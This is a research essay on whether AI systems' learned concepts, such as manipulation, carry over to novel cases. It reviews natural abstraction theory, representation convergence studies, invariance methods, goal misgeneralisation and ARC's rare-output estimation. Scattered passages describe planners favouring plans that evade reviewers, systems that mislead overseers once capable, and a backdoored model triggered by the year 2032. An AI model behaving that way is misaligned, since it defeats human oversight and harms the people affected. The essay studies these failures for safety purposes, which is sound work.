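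Unlike temperature in a gas, manipulation can be deliberately hidden. A skilled manipulator deletes the notes and keeps the victim away from his friends, and each step removes a source of evidence. The evidence is therefore least redundant in the cases where people most need the concept. A planner that searches for plans a reviewer will approve would also favor plans that leave little evidence, because those are easier to approve.

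Some related concepts do better because separate parts of the data can each reveal them. Wentworth and Lorell's examples include a die of unknown bias, where the first 500 rolls and the last 500 each reveal the bias. Similarly, a confidence trickster's dealings before and after some date might each show that he habitually manipulates people, even if no single sale does.

People's usage of the word "manipulation" may also be redundant. Let X₁ and X₂ be how two large groups of English speakers use it. We can recover the common pattern from either group, so a model that explains how the two are related needs to represent that pattern. This is a good reason to expect language models to have something close to the ordinary concept. But this latent contains only what both groups' usage determines. If speakers would disagree about a new kind of case, redundancy fails for that case. If they all fail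 to notice a deception, the shared pattern is what people *call* manipulation, which is the human simulator's concept and not the intended one.

### The premise that fails on new cases

Requiring two learners to agree on observables is a strong condition when the cases are new. Suppose Alice and Bob have both learned from data that contains no manipulation by text, and their predictions match on all of it. Alice expects a man who discovers that he was deceived by text to be as angry as one who was robbed. Bob, who has learned the physical-force rule, expects him not to care. Their distributions over such cases differ, so the theorem does not apply to Alice and Bob. Comparing their predictions on familiar plans would not reveal the difference.

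The premise that people and machines make the same predictions becomes less plausible in some ways as machines become more capable. People want advanced systems partly because they will predict some things better than people can, and in those areas their predictions must differ. Wentworth and Lorell allow Alice and Bob to disagree about other observables, as long as they agree about X₁ and X₂. The theorem can then still apply, but its guarantee covers only the part of the world where people already predict as well as the machine.

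The guarantee is also an average over the agreed distribution, so, like the classical bounds, it can hold even when errors on rare cases are large. If one plan in a million uses text to manipulate and the translation gets every such plan wrong, this adds at most about 0.00002 bits of error, thousands of times less than the error in the coin example.

### What the critics say is missing

Chan and colleagues wrote their critique before the 2025 theorem, but some of their objections still apply to it. The most important one for "manipulation" is that the results concern information, not how a system represents it. They give the example of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though its output contains all the information in its input. Likewise, Bob's latent may determine whether a plan is manipulative through a calculation far too long for anyone to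 carry out. Christiano and colleagues had a similar worry about the direct translator, because the predictor may contain the fact that the diamond is gone in a form that is hard to read out. Wentworth agreed with Chan and colleagues' criticism and said that it had become his main line of work.

A second objection is that which facts are redundant depends on how the world is divided into observations. If two particles are always close together, either both on the left or both on the right, the position of either one shows which side they are on, so this fact is redundant. If the same pair is described by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, only the centre of mass shows the side, and the fact is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, so the world has a preferred division into nearby regions, and that no sensible observer would use variables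 that mix several distant regions. The critics were not convinced, because physicists do use centres of mass. The 2025 paper assumes that the two agents agree on some division. For manipulation this assumption could fail, since people could divide the events by person, by message or by time, and each division makes different facts redundant.

The older theorems also described what happens at infinite distance, but most useful concepts apply at ordinary distances. For example, how fast a gear turns matters to someone a few feet away, but not to someone in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this criticism too, and the error bounds in the 2025 paper partly address it. He also accepted that no theorem yet showed that learners converge, that natural abstractions form a discrete set, or that they are small compared with the systems they summarise. Chan and colleagues recommended judging these claims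 mostly on other evidence, and complained that two years of theory had produced no major experiment.

The reviewed experimental evidence is mixed. Different image networks often develop similar internal circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But in another study, networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, still developed different representations, and separately trained copies of BERT, an early language model, generalised differently to new tasks. The BERT result is the most directly relevant to novel cases because it shows that learners with almost everything in common can extend what they have learned in different ways.

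### Sharks, dolphins and the concept of good

The LessWrong post *Convergent abstraction hypothesis* (May 2026) proposes the weaker claim that learners may reach the same concept when they face similar data and pressures, but may stop agreeing when their architecture or training changes. In the same way, sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies from very different-looking ancestors because both needed to swim fast. Their shape also depends on having a spine. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water without one, and they look nothing like sharks.

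The post accepts that learners converge on the same concepts, but not that this shows the concepts are features of the world. An apple has around 10^25 physical degrees of freedom, and treating it as one object with a position and a momentum is so much simpler than tracking them all that nearly any learner will do it. This kind of convergence should be robust. But concepts such as "money" and "promise" may depend on living among people or learning from their writing. Today's networks learn mostly from photographs and text that people made, so we cannot tell from their agreement whether nearly any learner would form a concept or only one exposed to people or their work.

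One commenter objected that the distinction is unclear, since wings evolve repeatedly only because physics limits how anything can fly. That is a fair point about wings, but the distinction matters in practice for values. If "good" is natural in the strong sense, a system that has learned it should keep it under further training. If it is shared only by systems trained in a certain way, the human and machine concepts may agree in most cases but differ when somebody optimises hard for what the machine classifies as good. The post's author does not know which is true.

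Another commenter suggested that moral instincts are adaptations to life as a social primate, so "good" might be common to all human cultures but foreign to intelligent creatures that lived like ants. Someone replied that instincts and concepts are different, since people are neither purely selfish nor purely altruistic but have both concepts. By that reasoning, an AI could learn "manipulation" from human writing without sharing any of the motives that led people to coin the word.

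### Measuring whether networks converge

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its *representation* of that input. Researchers compare two networks by giving them the same inputs and checking whether the same pairs of inputs have similar representations in both. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), a few early studies found that the representations of powerful models were more alike than those of weak models. A 2021 paper called this the "Anna Karenina scenario", in which successful models are all alike and each unsuccessful one fails in its own way.

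In 2024, Huh and colleagues extended the idea to networks that handle different kinds of data, and called their version the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. They gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The better a language model was at language, the more closely its representations of the captions resembled the vision models' representations of the pictures. They concluded that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

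In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why larger networks can look more alike than they are. First, wider networks represent each input with more numbers. The original comparison used 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, and some representations contained about eight times as many numbers as there were pairs, which makes accidental similarity more likely. Second, deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. With 24 layers in one network and 32 in the other, the reported score is the highest of 768, some of which will be high by luck.

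Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a permutation test:

1. Compute the similarity score in the usual way, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has the wrong one, and repeat the whole computation. Any similarity that remains is accidental.
3. Do this several hundred times, and take as a threshold the score that only 5 per cent of the results exceed.
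4. Report (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or zero if the score is below the threshold.

Suppose two small networks have a similarity score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and two large ones have a score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55. The corrected scores are 0.14 for the small pair and 0.11 for the large pair, so the large networks' higher raw score was an effect of size, not a sign that they are more alike.

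Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models. A common measure that compares the overall layout of two representations correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. Another measure is the share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks, which would be about 1 per cent by chance. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. More capable networks therefore agree more on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call this the *Aristotelian* representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one, because networks with the same overall layout would also have the same neighbours.

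*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the shared structure extends beyond neighbourhoods. For each model, the paper connects all 1,024 inputs into the network of links with the smallest possible total length, called a *minimum spanning tree*, and then counts how many of the 1,023 links two models share. After the same correction, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would explain, and the overlap generally grew with model size. Agreement fell quickly when the lengths of the shared links also had to match. Under a rule that reduces a link's credit to about 39 per cent for a 10 per cent difference in length, only 35 per cent of the original score remained. The trend with model size also became flatter. This is better evidence than the lower score that models agree less on lengths than on links, because a stricter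 rule lowers every score.

This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it appears. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. That may be why the tree measure and the neighbour measure have a correlation of 0.97.

Agreement about neighbours could still help with new cases. Suppose a system classifies a new plan by a vote among the ten most similar labelled plans. Two systems that pick the same ten will give the same answer, even if they disagree about every distance. If they share only six, and those six are evenly split, each system's other four decide its answer, so the two may disagree. Agreement about neighbours is less helpful for methods that depend on the distances themselves. Plaut and colleagues' agent, for example, asks for help when the nearest relevant case is too far away, and the measurements give little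 reason to expect one network's distances to match another's, or a person's.

Architecture can also limit convergence. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a pile of grains. Each network received its images through a different visual system. Those with transformer-based visual systems generally came to share more neighbours as training went on, but the one with a ResNet, an older design, did not. The ResNet version was also the worst planner in most of the environments, so its representation might have differed just because it learned poorly. But a learner can apparently do a task well and still organise it differently from others. In the maze, the ResNet version reached the goal in 76 per cent of trials, slightly more often than three of the transformer-based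 versions, and its representation was still the least similar.

### Agreement in the middle, disagreement at the edge

All these comparisons use ordinary inputs. The 1,024 pictures and captions come from Wikipedia, and an average over them would hardly change if two networks disagreed completely about one strange picture. *Adversarial examples* test agreement on unusual inputs directly. An attacker can start with a photograph that people and a network both classify as an apple, adjust its pixels by amounts that people barely notice, and make the network confident that it shows a toaster.

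A simple model shows why ordinary tests miss this. Suppose a classifier adds up a contribution from each of the 65,536 pixels in a 256 by 256 picture, and a barely visible change to one pixel raises or lowers the total by 0.001. Random changes to all the pixels mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.26. If an attacker chooses the direction of each change, they add up to about 65. Random noise is then practically certain not to turn a photograph that is 10 points away from being classified as a "toaster" into one, but an attacker can easily do so. The network and people can agree on many pictures that are each this close to a picture they disagree on.

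The *Convergent abstraction hypothesis* post treats such pictures as evidence that the network has learned a concept of "apple" somewhat different from the human one. It adds that even without an attacker, someone who asks for the most apple-like picture possible gets something that people would not call an apple. Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces would be a failure of this kind.

The post also describes an experiment by Fort and colleagues that made the concepts agree much better. They trained classifiers on copies of each picture at several resolutions and required consistent answers across them. Attacks on these classifiers had to make changes that people could understand. One attack turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes. For plans, the equivalent would be a classifier that a planner can satisfy only by making a plan less manipulative. Engineers might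 try requiring the same verdict on a plan in outline and in full detail, but nobody has shown that this would have a similar effect. An outline that left out a lie in the full plan would also look harmless.

These results count against relying on convergence under search pressure, but they don't show that convergence is useless, because changing the architecture moved the machine's boundary towards the human one. However, the engineers had to find that change, and they could tell that it worked only because people can see at a glance whether a picture shows an elephant.

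### Do people and models agree about values?

Direct comparisons of models with people mostly concern objects and scenes. In *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues compared 630 models with brain scans of four people looking at natural photographs, and presented the results as evidence that models and brains are aligned. Even a perfect match would reveal little about manipulation, because photographs seldom show it.

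The judgements that Hossain and colleagues collected come closer. Their three strongest language models matched the human labels much less often on safety than on general preferences. We would expect this if convergence weakens as concepts become more value-laden, a possibility Taylor had left open. The gap could also arise because the people who labelled the safety data disagreed more among themselves. If a typical labeller agrees with the considered majority 75 per cent of the time, a model that always matched that majority would match only 75 per cent of the labels. All three models also learned from a great deal of human writing, so even high agreement would not show that an independent learner would find the same concept.

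Sotala proposed comparing the structure of concepts instead of single answers. In one study he describes, a program learned from the brain activity of all but one participant as they read the names of tools and dwellings. It could then tell whether the remaining participant was looking at a drawing of a tool or a dwelling, and did so reliably for eight of the twelve participants. Sotala suggested looking for a similar translation between people and machines.

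Engineers could do this for manipulation without brain scans. For each of 1,000 plans, well-informed people would pick the ten others that it most resembles morally, and the engineers would count how many of these are among the model's ten nearest neighbours. Shuffling the plans would show how much overlap to expect by chance. The engineers should report results separately for plans that involve violence, contracts, deceit and emotional pressure, because a high average could hide a failure in one category. If the overlap were high for violence and close to chance for deceit, they would have no reason to expect the model to extend "forcing" to the messages as people would. If it were high for both, they could repeat the test on plans that a planner had altered to get past the model.

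## Inferring reliability from many past changes of context

People often come to trust a colleague's judgement after watching it hold up in several different jobs, without examining the concepts behind it. In 2015 Taylor suggested a similar basis for trusting machines. She thought that bad handling of novel edge cases might be a form of "meta-overfitting", in which a system has learned accidental features of its training contexts rather than of individual training examples. If a system handled a series of new contexts well, people could have some confidence that it would handle the next one. Taylor said this might work, but she still wanted to prepare for the case where it doesn't.

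Loosemore's plan relied on a similar idea. He wanted developers to raise an AI from infancy to adulthood and check for deviations in its motives throughout.

### Counting contexts

A context is a setting with its own kinds of plan, such as debt collection, hospital care or charity fundraising. The engineers hold the learned concept fixed and test it in n contexts that played no part in its training. If it fails in a share p of all contexts, and the n contexts are independent random draws, it passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. The engineers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any p that makes this probability less than 5 per cent. After 30 contexts without a failure, p could still be almost 10 per cent. Lowering this upper limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 contexts without a failure.

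Checking whether the system failed in a context also takes work. By the same arithmetic, detecting an error rate of one plan in 1,000 takes about 3,000 carefully labelled plans per context, or 90,000 for 30 contexts.

The calculation also requires the system to stay fixed. If the engineers retrain it after a failure, the contexts so far become training data and the count returns to zero. Choosing among systems causes a similar problem. If 20 systems each fail independently in 10 per cent of contexts, any one of them has only a 4 per cent chance of passing 30 contexts, but the chance that at least one does is about 58 per cent. Engineers who deploy whichever system has a perfect record may be deploying a lucky one, which is literally meta-overfitting.

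Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, worked out a general theory of this kind. His learner faces a series of tasks, each an independent draw from a source Q, and gets some labelled examples of each. It chooses among several hypothesis classes, looking for one that contains a good rule for most tasks from Q. Write C for a measure of how many essentially different classes it can choose from. With enough examples per task, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error that a class allows on new tasks exceeds its average on the training tasks by at most ε if the number of tasks is at least

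(256/ε²) × ln(8C/δ).

For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and C = 1,000, this comes to about 307,000 tasks. Worst-case figures like this can far exceed what a learner needs in practice. In an earlier experiment that Baxter describes, a distance measure learned from 400 Japanese characters worked for learning 2,600 others.

Even with that many tasks, the theorem limits only the average error across new tasks. If that average is 10 per cent, the best available rule could still be wrong half the time on up to a fifth of the tasks. Baxter's learner also receives labelled examples of each new task before it has to perform, but a system about to send its first manipulative message has no such examples.

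### Contexts that the system creates

Both calculations still rely on an i.i.d. assumption, because they require contexts, instead of cases, to be independent draws from one source. Thirty hospitals in one country may provide little more evidence than a single context would. A more serious problem is that a system's own growing power can create contexts unlike any before.

If 31 contexts come from one source in random order, there is a 1 in 31 chance that the system has the most power in the last one. If the system gains power with each step, it always has the most power in the last one. Perhaps in the first 30 contexts the system could write only messages whose effects its reviewers understood, and in the 31st it can write messages that mislead them. The earlier contexts all had competent reviewers, much as all the photos of tanks in Yudkowsky's story were taken on cloudy days. Loosemore's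 plan to raise an AI in stages has this difficulty at every stage. Small steps help if problems start small, but a system may show no sign of manipulating its reviewers until it is able to.

A planner may also be able to choose its context. It could move its fundraising to whichever country has the recipients its learned concept protects least. A failure rate of one context in 1,000 is then not the relevant figure.

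Theorists, who usually call a context a "domain", have begun to study such cases. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives a tight answer to the question in its title, using a quantity called the domain shattering dimension. *Rural Readiness* (2026) studies the case where an adversary chooses the domains. It proves lower bounds on how much data a learner needs, gives methods that come close to them, and examines how much labelled samples from the new domain help.

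### Looking for what stays the same

Counting a concept's successes reduces each context to a pass or a fail. Engineers can learn more by comparing contexts to see which clues keep the same relation to the labels.

In 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed a method of this kind called *invariant causal prediction*. It assumes that the direct causes of a label always produce it in the same way, while other things vary between contexts. For example, 90 per cent of plans that mention money might be forcing in debt collection and 20 per cent in fundraising, while 95 per cent of plans that involve a threat are forcing in both. The method would drop money as a clue and keep threats.

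In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks, whose inputs are pixels or words instead of ready-made clues. Their method, *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), looks for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is the best possible in every training context.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many contexts this takes. In its model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and d others have a relation that changes with the context. Suppose two features change, urgency and mentions of money. In debt collection, forcing plans score on average 3 for urgency and 1 for money. In fundraising, they average 1 and 3. Other plans average the negatives of these scores. The sum of the two scores then averages 4 for forcing plans in both contexts. If the scores are also equally spread out in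 both, the sum looks like an invariant clue, although neither feature is invariant. A third context with averages of 2 and 0.5 shows that the sum is not invariant either, because it averages 2.5 there. No other weighted sum of the two features has the same non-zero average in all three contexts.

In general, d contexts are too few to expose every false clue of this kind, but d + 1 are usually enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when the observations are a linear function of the features, IRM finds the right rule if there are more than d contexts. With d or fewer, IRM relies on changing features, and a rule that uses only those features can score better in training than the right one.

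With ten changing features, 11 contexts would therefore be enough for a guarantee that covers every context the model allows, including one a planner picks. Counting successes cannot provide such a guarantee, however many contexts are observed. But realistic data usually have far more changing features than contexts. When the observations are not a linear function of the features, some rules also come very close to satisfying IRM and match the right rule almost perfectly in training, but behave like an ordinary classifier in any context that differs enough. If the relation between the changing features and the label reverses, such a rule is almost always wrong.

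Manipulation raises further difficulties. If no training context contains manipulation by text, the physical-force rule fits the labels in every context, so it is as invariant as the intended concept. Adding contexts helps only if the two rules disagree in some of them. The search for causes can also find the wrong cause. The reviewer's opinion of the plan directly produces the label, so if reviewers everywhere miss the same deceptions, "a reviewer would object" is the most invariant rule. Finally, the intended concept may itself vary between contexts. Ten phone calls in a day may be pressure from a salesman but concern from a daughter. Unless the system's features include the relationship, a method that keeps only constant clues will discard the number of calls as a clue.

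### Does the search for invariance work?

The best-known comparison is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). It used seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, each time leaving out one domain for testing. They compared eight methods designed for this problem with ordinary training, which minimises the error on all the training images together. Ordinary training had an average accuracy of 67.0 per cent, IRM had 66.0, and the best of the other methods had 67.2.

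One of the collections contains coloured digits. In two domains, colour is a good clue to the label, and in the third the relation is reversed. IRM and ordinary training both scored about 52 per cent here when the researchers chose each method's settings with data from the training domains. With settings chosen using the test domain, IRM reached 70.2 per cent and ordinary training 58.5. IRM could find a better rule, but the researchers could not tell from the training domains which settings would find it. On the reversed domain, which is especially hard, *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports an accuracy of 21.1 per cent for ordinary training, 21.5 for IRM and 59.9 for the paper's own method.

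Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried something close to Taylor's suggestion. They chose settings by how well the network performed on a training domain withheld from it. For ordinary training, this lowered the average accuracy from 67.0 to 63.8 per cent. Most of the loss came from the coloured digits, where withholding a second domain leaves only one to train on, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen with hundreds of contexts. In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) recommend choosing settings the same way, with ordinary training and a penalty on complexity. They base this on a bound for unseen domains that depends on the model's complexity.

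Later results differ in some respects. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares methods on photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Ordinary training scored 83.8 per cent, IRM 81.1, and the best method 87.3. The best method sends different inputs to different parts of a network, so the gain may come more from a better network than from a better way of finding invariances. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still attributes most of the gains reported before 2020 to inconsistent testing, and says that methods which do well on artificial shifts often do much worse on natural ones.

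The tests have also become dated. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains in standard collections are not clearly separate, and that CLIP, a large model trained on images and text, does well on them without further training. This may be because CLIP saw the same or similar images during its original training. If a model has learned from much of the internet, engineers trying to count contexts may struggle to find 30 that are new to it, let alone 3,000.

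A classifier's average accuracy after a shift can sometimes be predicted from its accuracy before the shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many image classifiers before and after a shift. Classifiers that were more accurate before the shift were also more accurate after it, across different architectures, training times and amounts of data, and the relation was closer than existing theory would predict. If classifiers with 90 per cent accuracy before the shift have 70 per cent after it, and those with 95 per cent have 80, engineers can expect a classifier with 93 per cent to have about 76.

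They can draw this line only after measuring some classifiers on labelled cases from the new context. The relation was weaker for some artificial image distortions and for classifying tissue samples from different hospitals. The relation also cannot help choose between two rules that both score 100 per cent before the shift, such as the physical-force rule and the intended concept.

### What a robust system must know

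Success across contexts might also be evidence about what a system knows. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that copes with a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, meaning a model of what influences what and how strongly.

The proof shows how to infer this model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent classifies plans that other people have written. It can clear a plan, for a payoff of 1 if the plan is harmless and −1 if it is harmful, or refer it to a person, for a payoff of 0. An experimenter can change the plans and tells the agent how. With probability q, the experimenter makes the plan harmless, and otherwise makes its sender lie. Let h be the probability that a plan with a lying sender is harmful. Clearing the plan then has an average payoff of q + (1 − q)(1 − 2h). If the agent starts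 to clear plans when q rises above 0.2, this average must be zero at q = 0.2, so the experimenter can infer that h is 0.625. By combining many such changes, the experimenter can recover every causal relation that affects the payoff.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must do well after every change of this type to any relevant variable, and after every random mixture of such changes.
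- The payoffs must be known, and the best choice must depend on the state of the environment.
- The agent's choice must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its payoff. This holds for a classifier but not for a planner.
- A few finely balanced environments are exceptions.

If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate, with an error proportional to the shortfall. Weak causal relations may then be impossible to detect.

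Richens and Everitt expected that the condition about the agent's influence could be dropped. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation" (mediation is the technical term for such influence). *General agents contain world models* (2025) and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continue this line of work.

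The first condition is far stronger than a good record in 30 contexts. It also leaves out some important shifts, such as the invention of a new way of reaching people. This adds a variable to the environment, and Richens and Everitt note that their framework does not naturally represent added variables as changes to existing ones.

Where the theorem applies, it offers some hope for value-laden concepts. Researchers have defined harm, deception and manipulation using causal models, but critics have doubted that anyone could obtain the models these definitions need. By the theorem, a sufficiently robust agent must already contain such a model, and people could extract it.

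The theorem does not show what the agent will use its model for. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good choices for *any* payoff that depends on the variables in the model. A system that knows exactly how lies lead to harm can use this knowledge to protect the lonely man or to deceive him. Its record shows only that similar choices have served both its goal and the intended one so far.

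### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a system can keep its skills in a new context but pursue the wrong goal. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

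A program generates the levels, so they vary widely. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 of them. If an agent succeeded on 100,000 fresh levels from the same program, the counting argument would put its failure rate on the next one below 0.003 per cent. This would be correct for levels from that program but useless once the coin moved, because only the obstacles had varied and the coin had always been at the end of the level.

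When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Other goals were harder to correct. A simulated mouse learned to run to the upper right corner of a maze, where the cheese had always been. When the cheese's position varied within a region around that corner, the mouse still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large.

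Sometimes the training data do not even favour the intended goal over others. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, and only the designers can say whether that was a mistake.

### Training on the levels that matter

The 2 per cent figure was too low for some other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from a substitute. To learn the intended goal, ordinary training needed a share of about 1 per cent in one maze game and about 10 per cent in two other games.

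To illustrate their explanation, suppose the best possible score is 1 and training stops once an agent scores within 0.02 of it. If the cheese is away from the corner in only 1 per cent of training levels, an agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01, so training may stop with that agent. In use, when the cheese is nearly always elsewhere, the same agent nearly always fails.

They propose replacing the fixed mixture of levels with an adversary that looks for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that its score is far below the best possible. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is highest where the cheese is far from the corner, so the adversary supplies more of those levels until the mouse changes its behaviour. Search pressure makes a planner dangerous, but here it helps engineers correct the agent. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle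 have zero regret on every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level in the space, however rare the level was at first.

In the experiments, one version of the adversary kept and replayed levels with high regret, and another also made small edits to them. Both worked with much rarer goal-separating levels than ordinary training could handle. Given the exact regret, the editing version succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. In practice nobody knows the best possible score, so the adversary has to estimate it from the agent's best score so far on that level. In a game with keys and chests, the agent rarely got a high score on the separating levels by chance, so the adversary underestimated its regret there and the editing version did worse than ordinary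 training. When no training level separated the goals, the method worked only if the edits could create one that did.

To use this for "forcing", engineers would need a simulator that includes deception through text, and a correct score for each plan the adversary finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable score but acknowledge that scores may be wrong in unusual cases. If a message deceives the reviewer as well as the lonely man, the reviewer gives the plan full marks, so its measured regret is zero and the adversary moves on to other plans.

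## Finding reasons for good behaviour inside the network

A network's weights might show engineers whether it recognises forcing only by detecting weapons, restraint and threats, which a perfect record can't show. An engineer who knew that the network relied on these clues for its correct answers could predict, without having seen any examples of manipulation by text, that it would not classify the messages to the lonely man as forcing.

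The Alignment Research Center, which also worked on eliciting latent knowledge, wants to automate such predictions. Its research assumes that when a network does something surprising, such as never approving a bad plan, the network's structure contains a reason. It also assumes that a program can find that reason and use it to predict how the network behaves on untested inputs.

### Presuming independence until someone finds a connection

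Proving things about a large network is usually infeasible, because a proof has to rule out every coincidence that might have been overlooked. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the weaker reasoning that mathematicians use when they lack a proof. If we know the probabilities of A and B but nothing about how they are related, our best guess for the probability of both is the product. This is the *presumption of independence*. A *heuristic argument* is an estimate that rests on this presumption, and people revise the estimate when someone points out a connection.

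Their small example is a circuit with three random input bits. It outputs 1 when exactly one of two internal gates outputs 1, and each gate does so with probability 3/8. If the gates were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 47 per cent. But the gates share an input, so both output 1 with probability 1/4, not the 9/64 that independence would imply. Taking this into account changes the estimate to 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/4, which is the exact probability.

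Christiano and colleagues want a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and always returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but they know of no estimator that has all six.

A valid argument could make even an ideal estimator less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error grows from 1 to 2. Someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some, so search pressure can affect explanations as well as plans.

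### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. In 2025, Eric Neyman made this idea precise in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

The conjecture concerns *reversible* circuits, in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs. Each circuit C turns a string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a verifier V, running in polynomial time, that receives a reversible circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

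- for every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1, meaning that V accepts;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

A random circuit would have P only by a very unlikely coincidence. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all the strings, each of these inputs has a 2^(−n) chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is about e^(−2^n), which for n = 10 is about 10^−445. But a circuit that flips every bit obviously has P, because it turns the zeros at the end into ones.

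If the conjecture is true, every circuit with this property has a reason short enough for an efficient program to check. That would support the centre's belief that networks have explanations, but it would not show how to find them. V's acceptance would also not prove that a circuit has the property. Some circuits leave the first n bits alone and scramble the rest, and only about 1/e of these, or 37 per cent, have the property. V has to accept those that do, and presumably it cannot distinguish them from the others. A verifier that accepted exactly the circuits with the property would exist only if NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

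If the conjecture is false, some circuits have the property for no reason that an efficient program could check. The centre might then stop believing that networks are explainable in its sense, and might change direction. The conjecture could also fail because of a flaw in its wording. The researchers dropped an earlier version partly because a verifier could satisfy it by testing the circuit on a few random inputs.

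The principle does not cover every lucky result. Jacob Hilton, the centre's vice-president of research, points out that ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. If engineers picked a network from many because its record was perfect, that record may also be due to luck.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

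*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests whether looking inside a network helps to estimate how often it produces a rare output. Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, which predict the next token (a word or part of one). The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as English words or fragments of Python code. For each kind and each model, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs and picked 256 tokens that the model predicted with a frequency between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested how well different methods could estimate these frequencies with only 65,536 runs, in which plain sampling would usually not produce the token at all.

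They compared four methods of two types. *Importance sampling* searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for how much more common the search makes those inputs. If one in ten inputs from the search produces the token, and these inputs are 100 million times as common in the search as under the original distribution, the estimate is 0.1 × 10^−8, or one in a billion. One version of this method adjusted each position in the text separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could find combinations of tokens that matter together.

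*Activation extrapolation* works without finding any input that produces the token. The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score. The better version splits the network's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

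The two importance sampling methods did best. The splitting method came next, and the bell curve method was barely better than always guessing the same number. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one using separate adjustments worked better on the smaller models, and the one using a random walk worked better on the larger ones.

Importance sampling is close to what engineers already do when they search for failures, and it fails when they can't find any inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with a 256-bit output. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate that each output has a probability of about 2^−256. Inputs that make a harmful network misbehave could be just as hard to find. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves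 well until it detects that the year is 2032. If it recognises the year from evidence that testers cannot fake, they may never trigger the bad behaviour.

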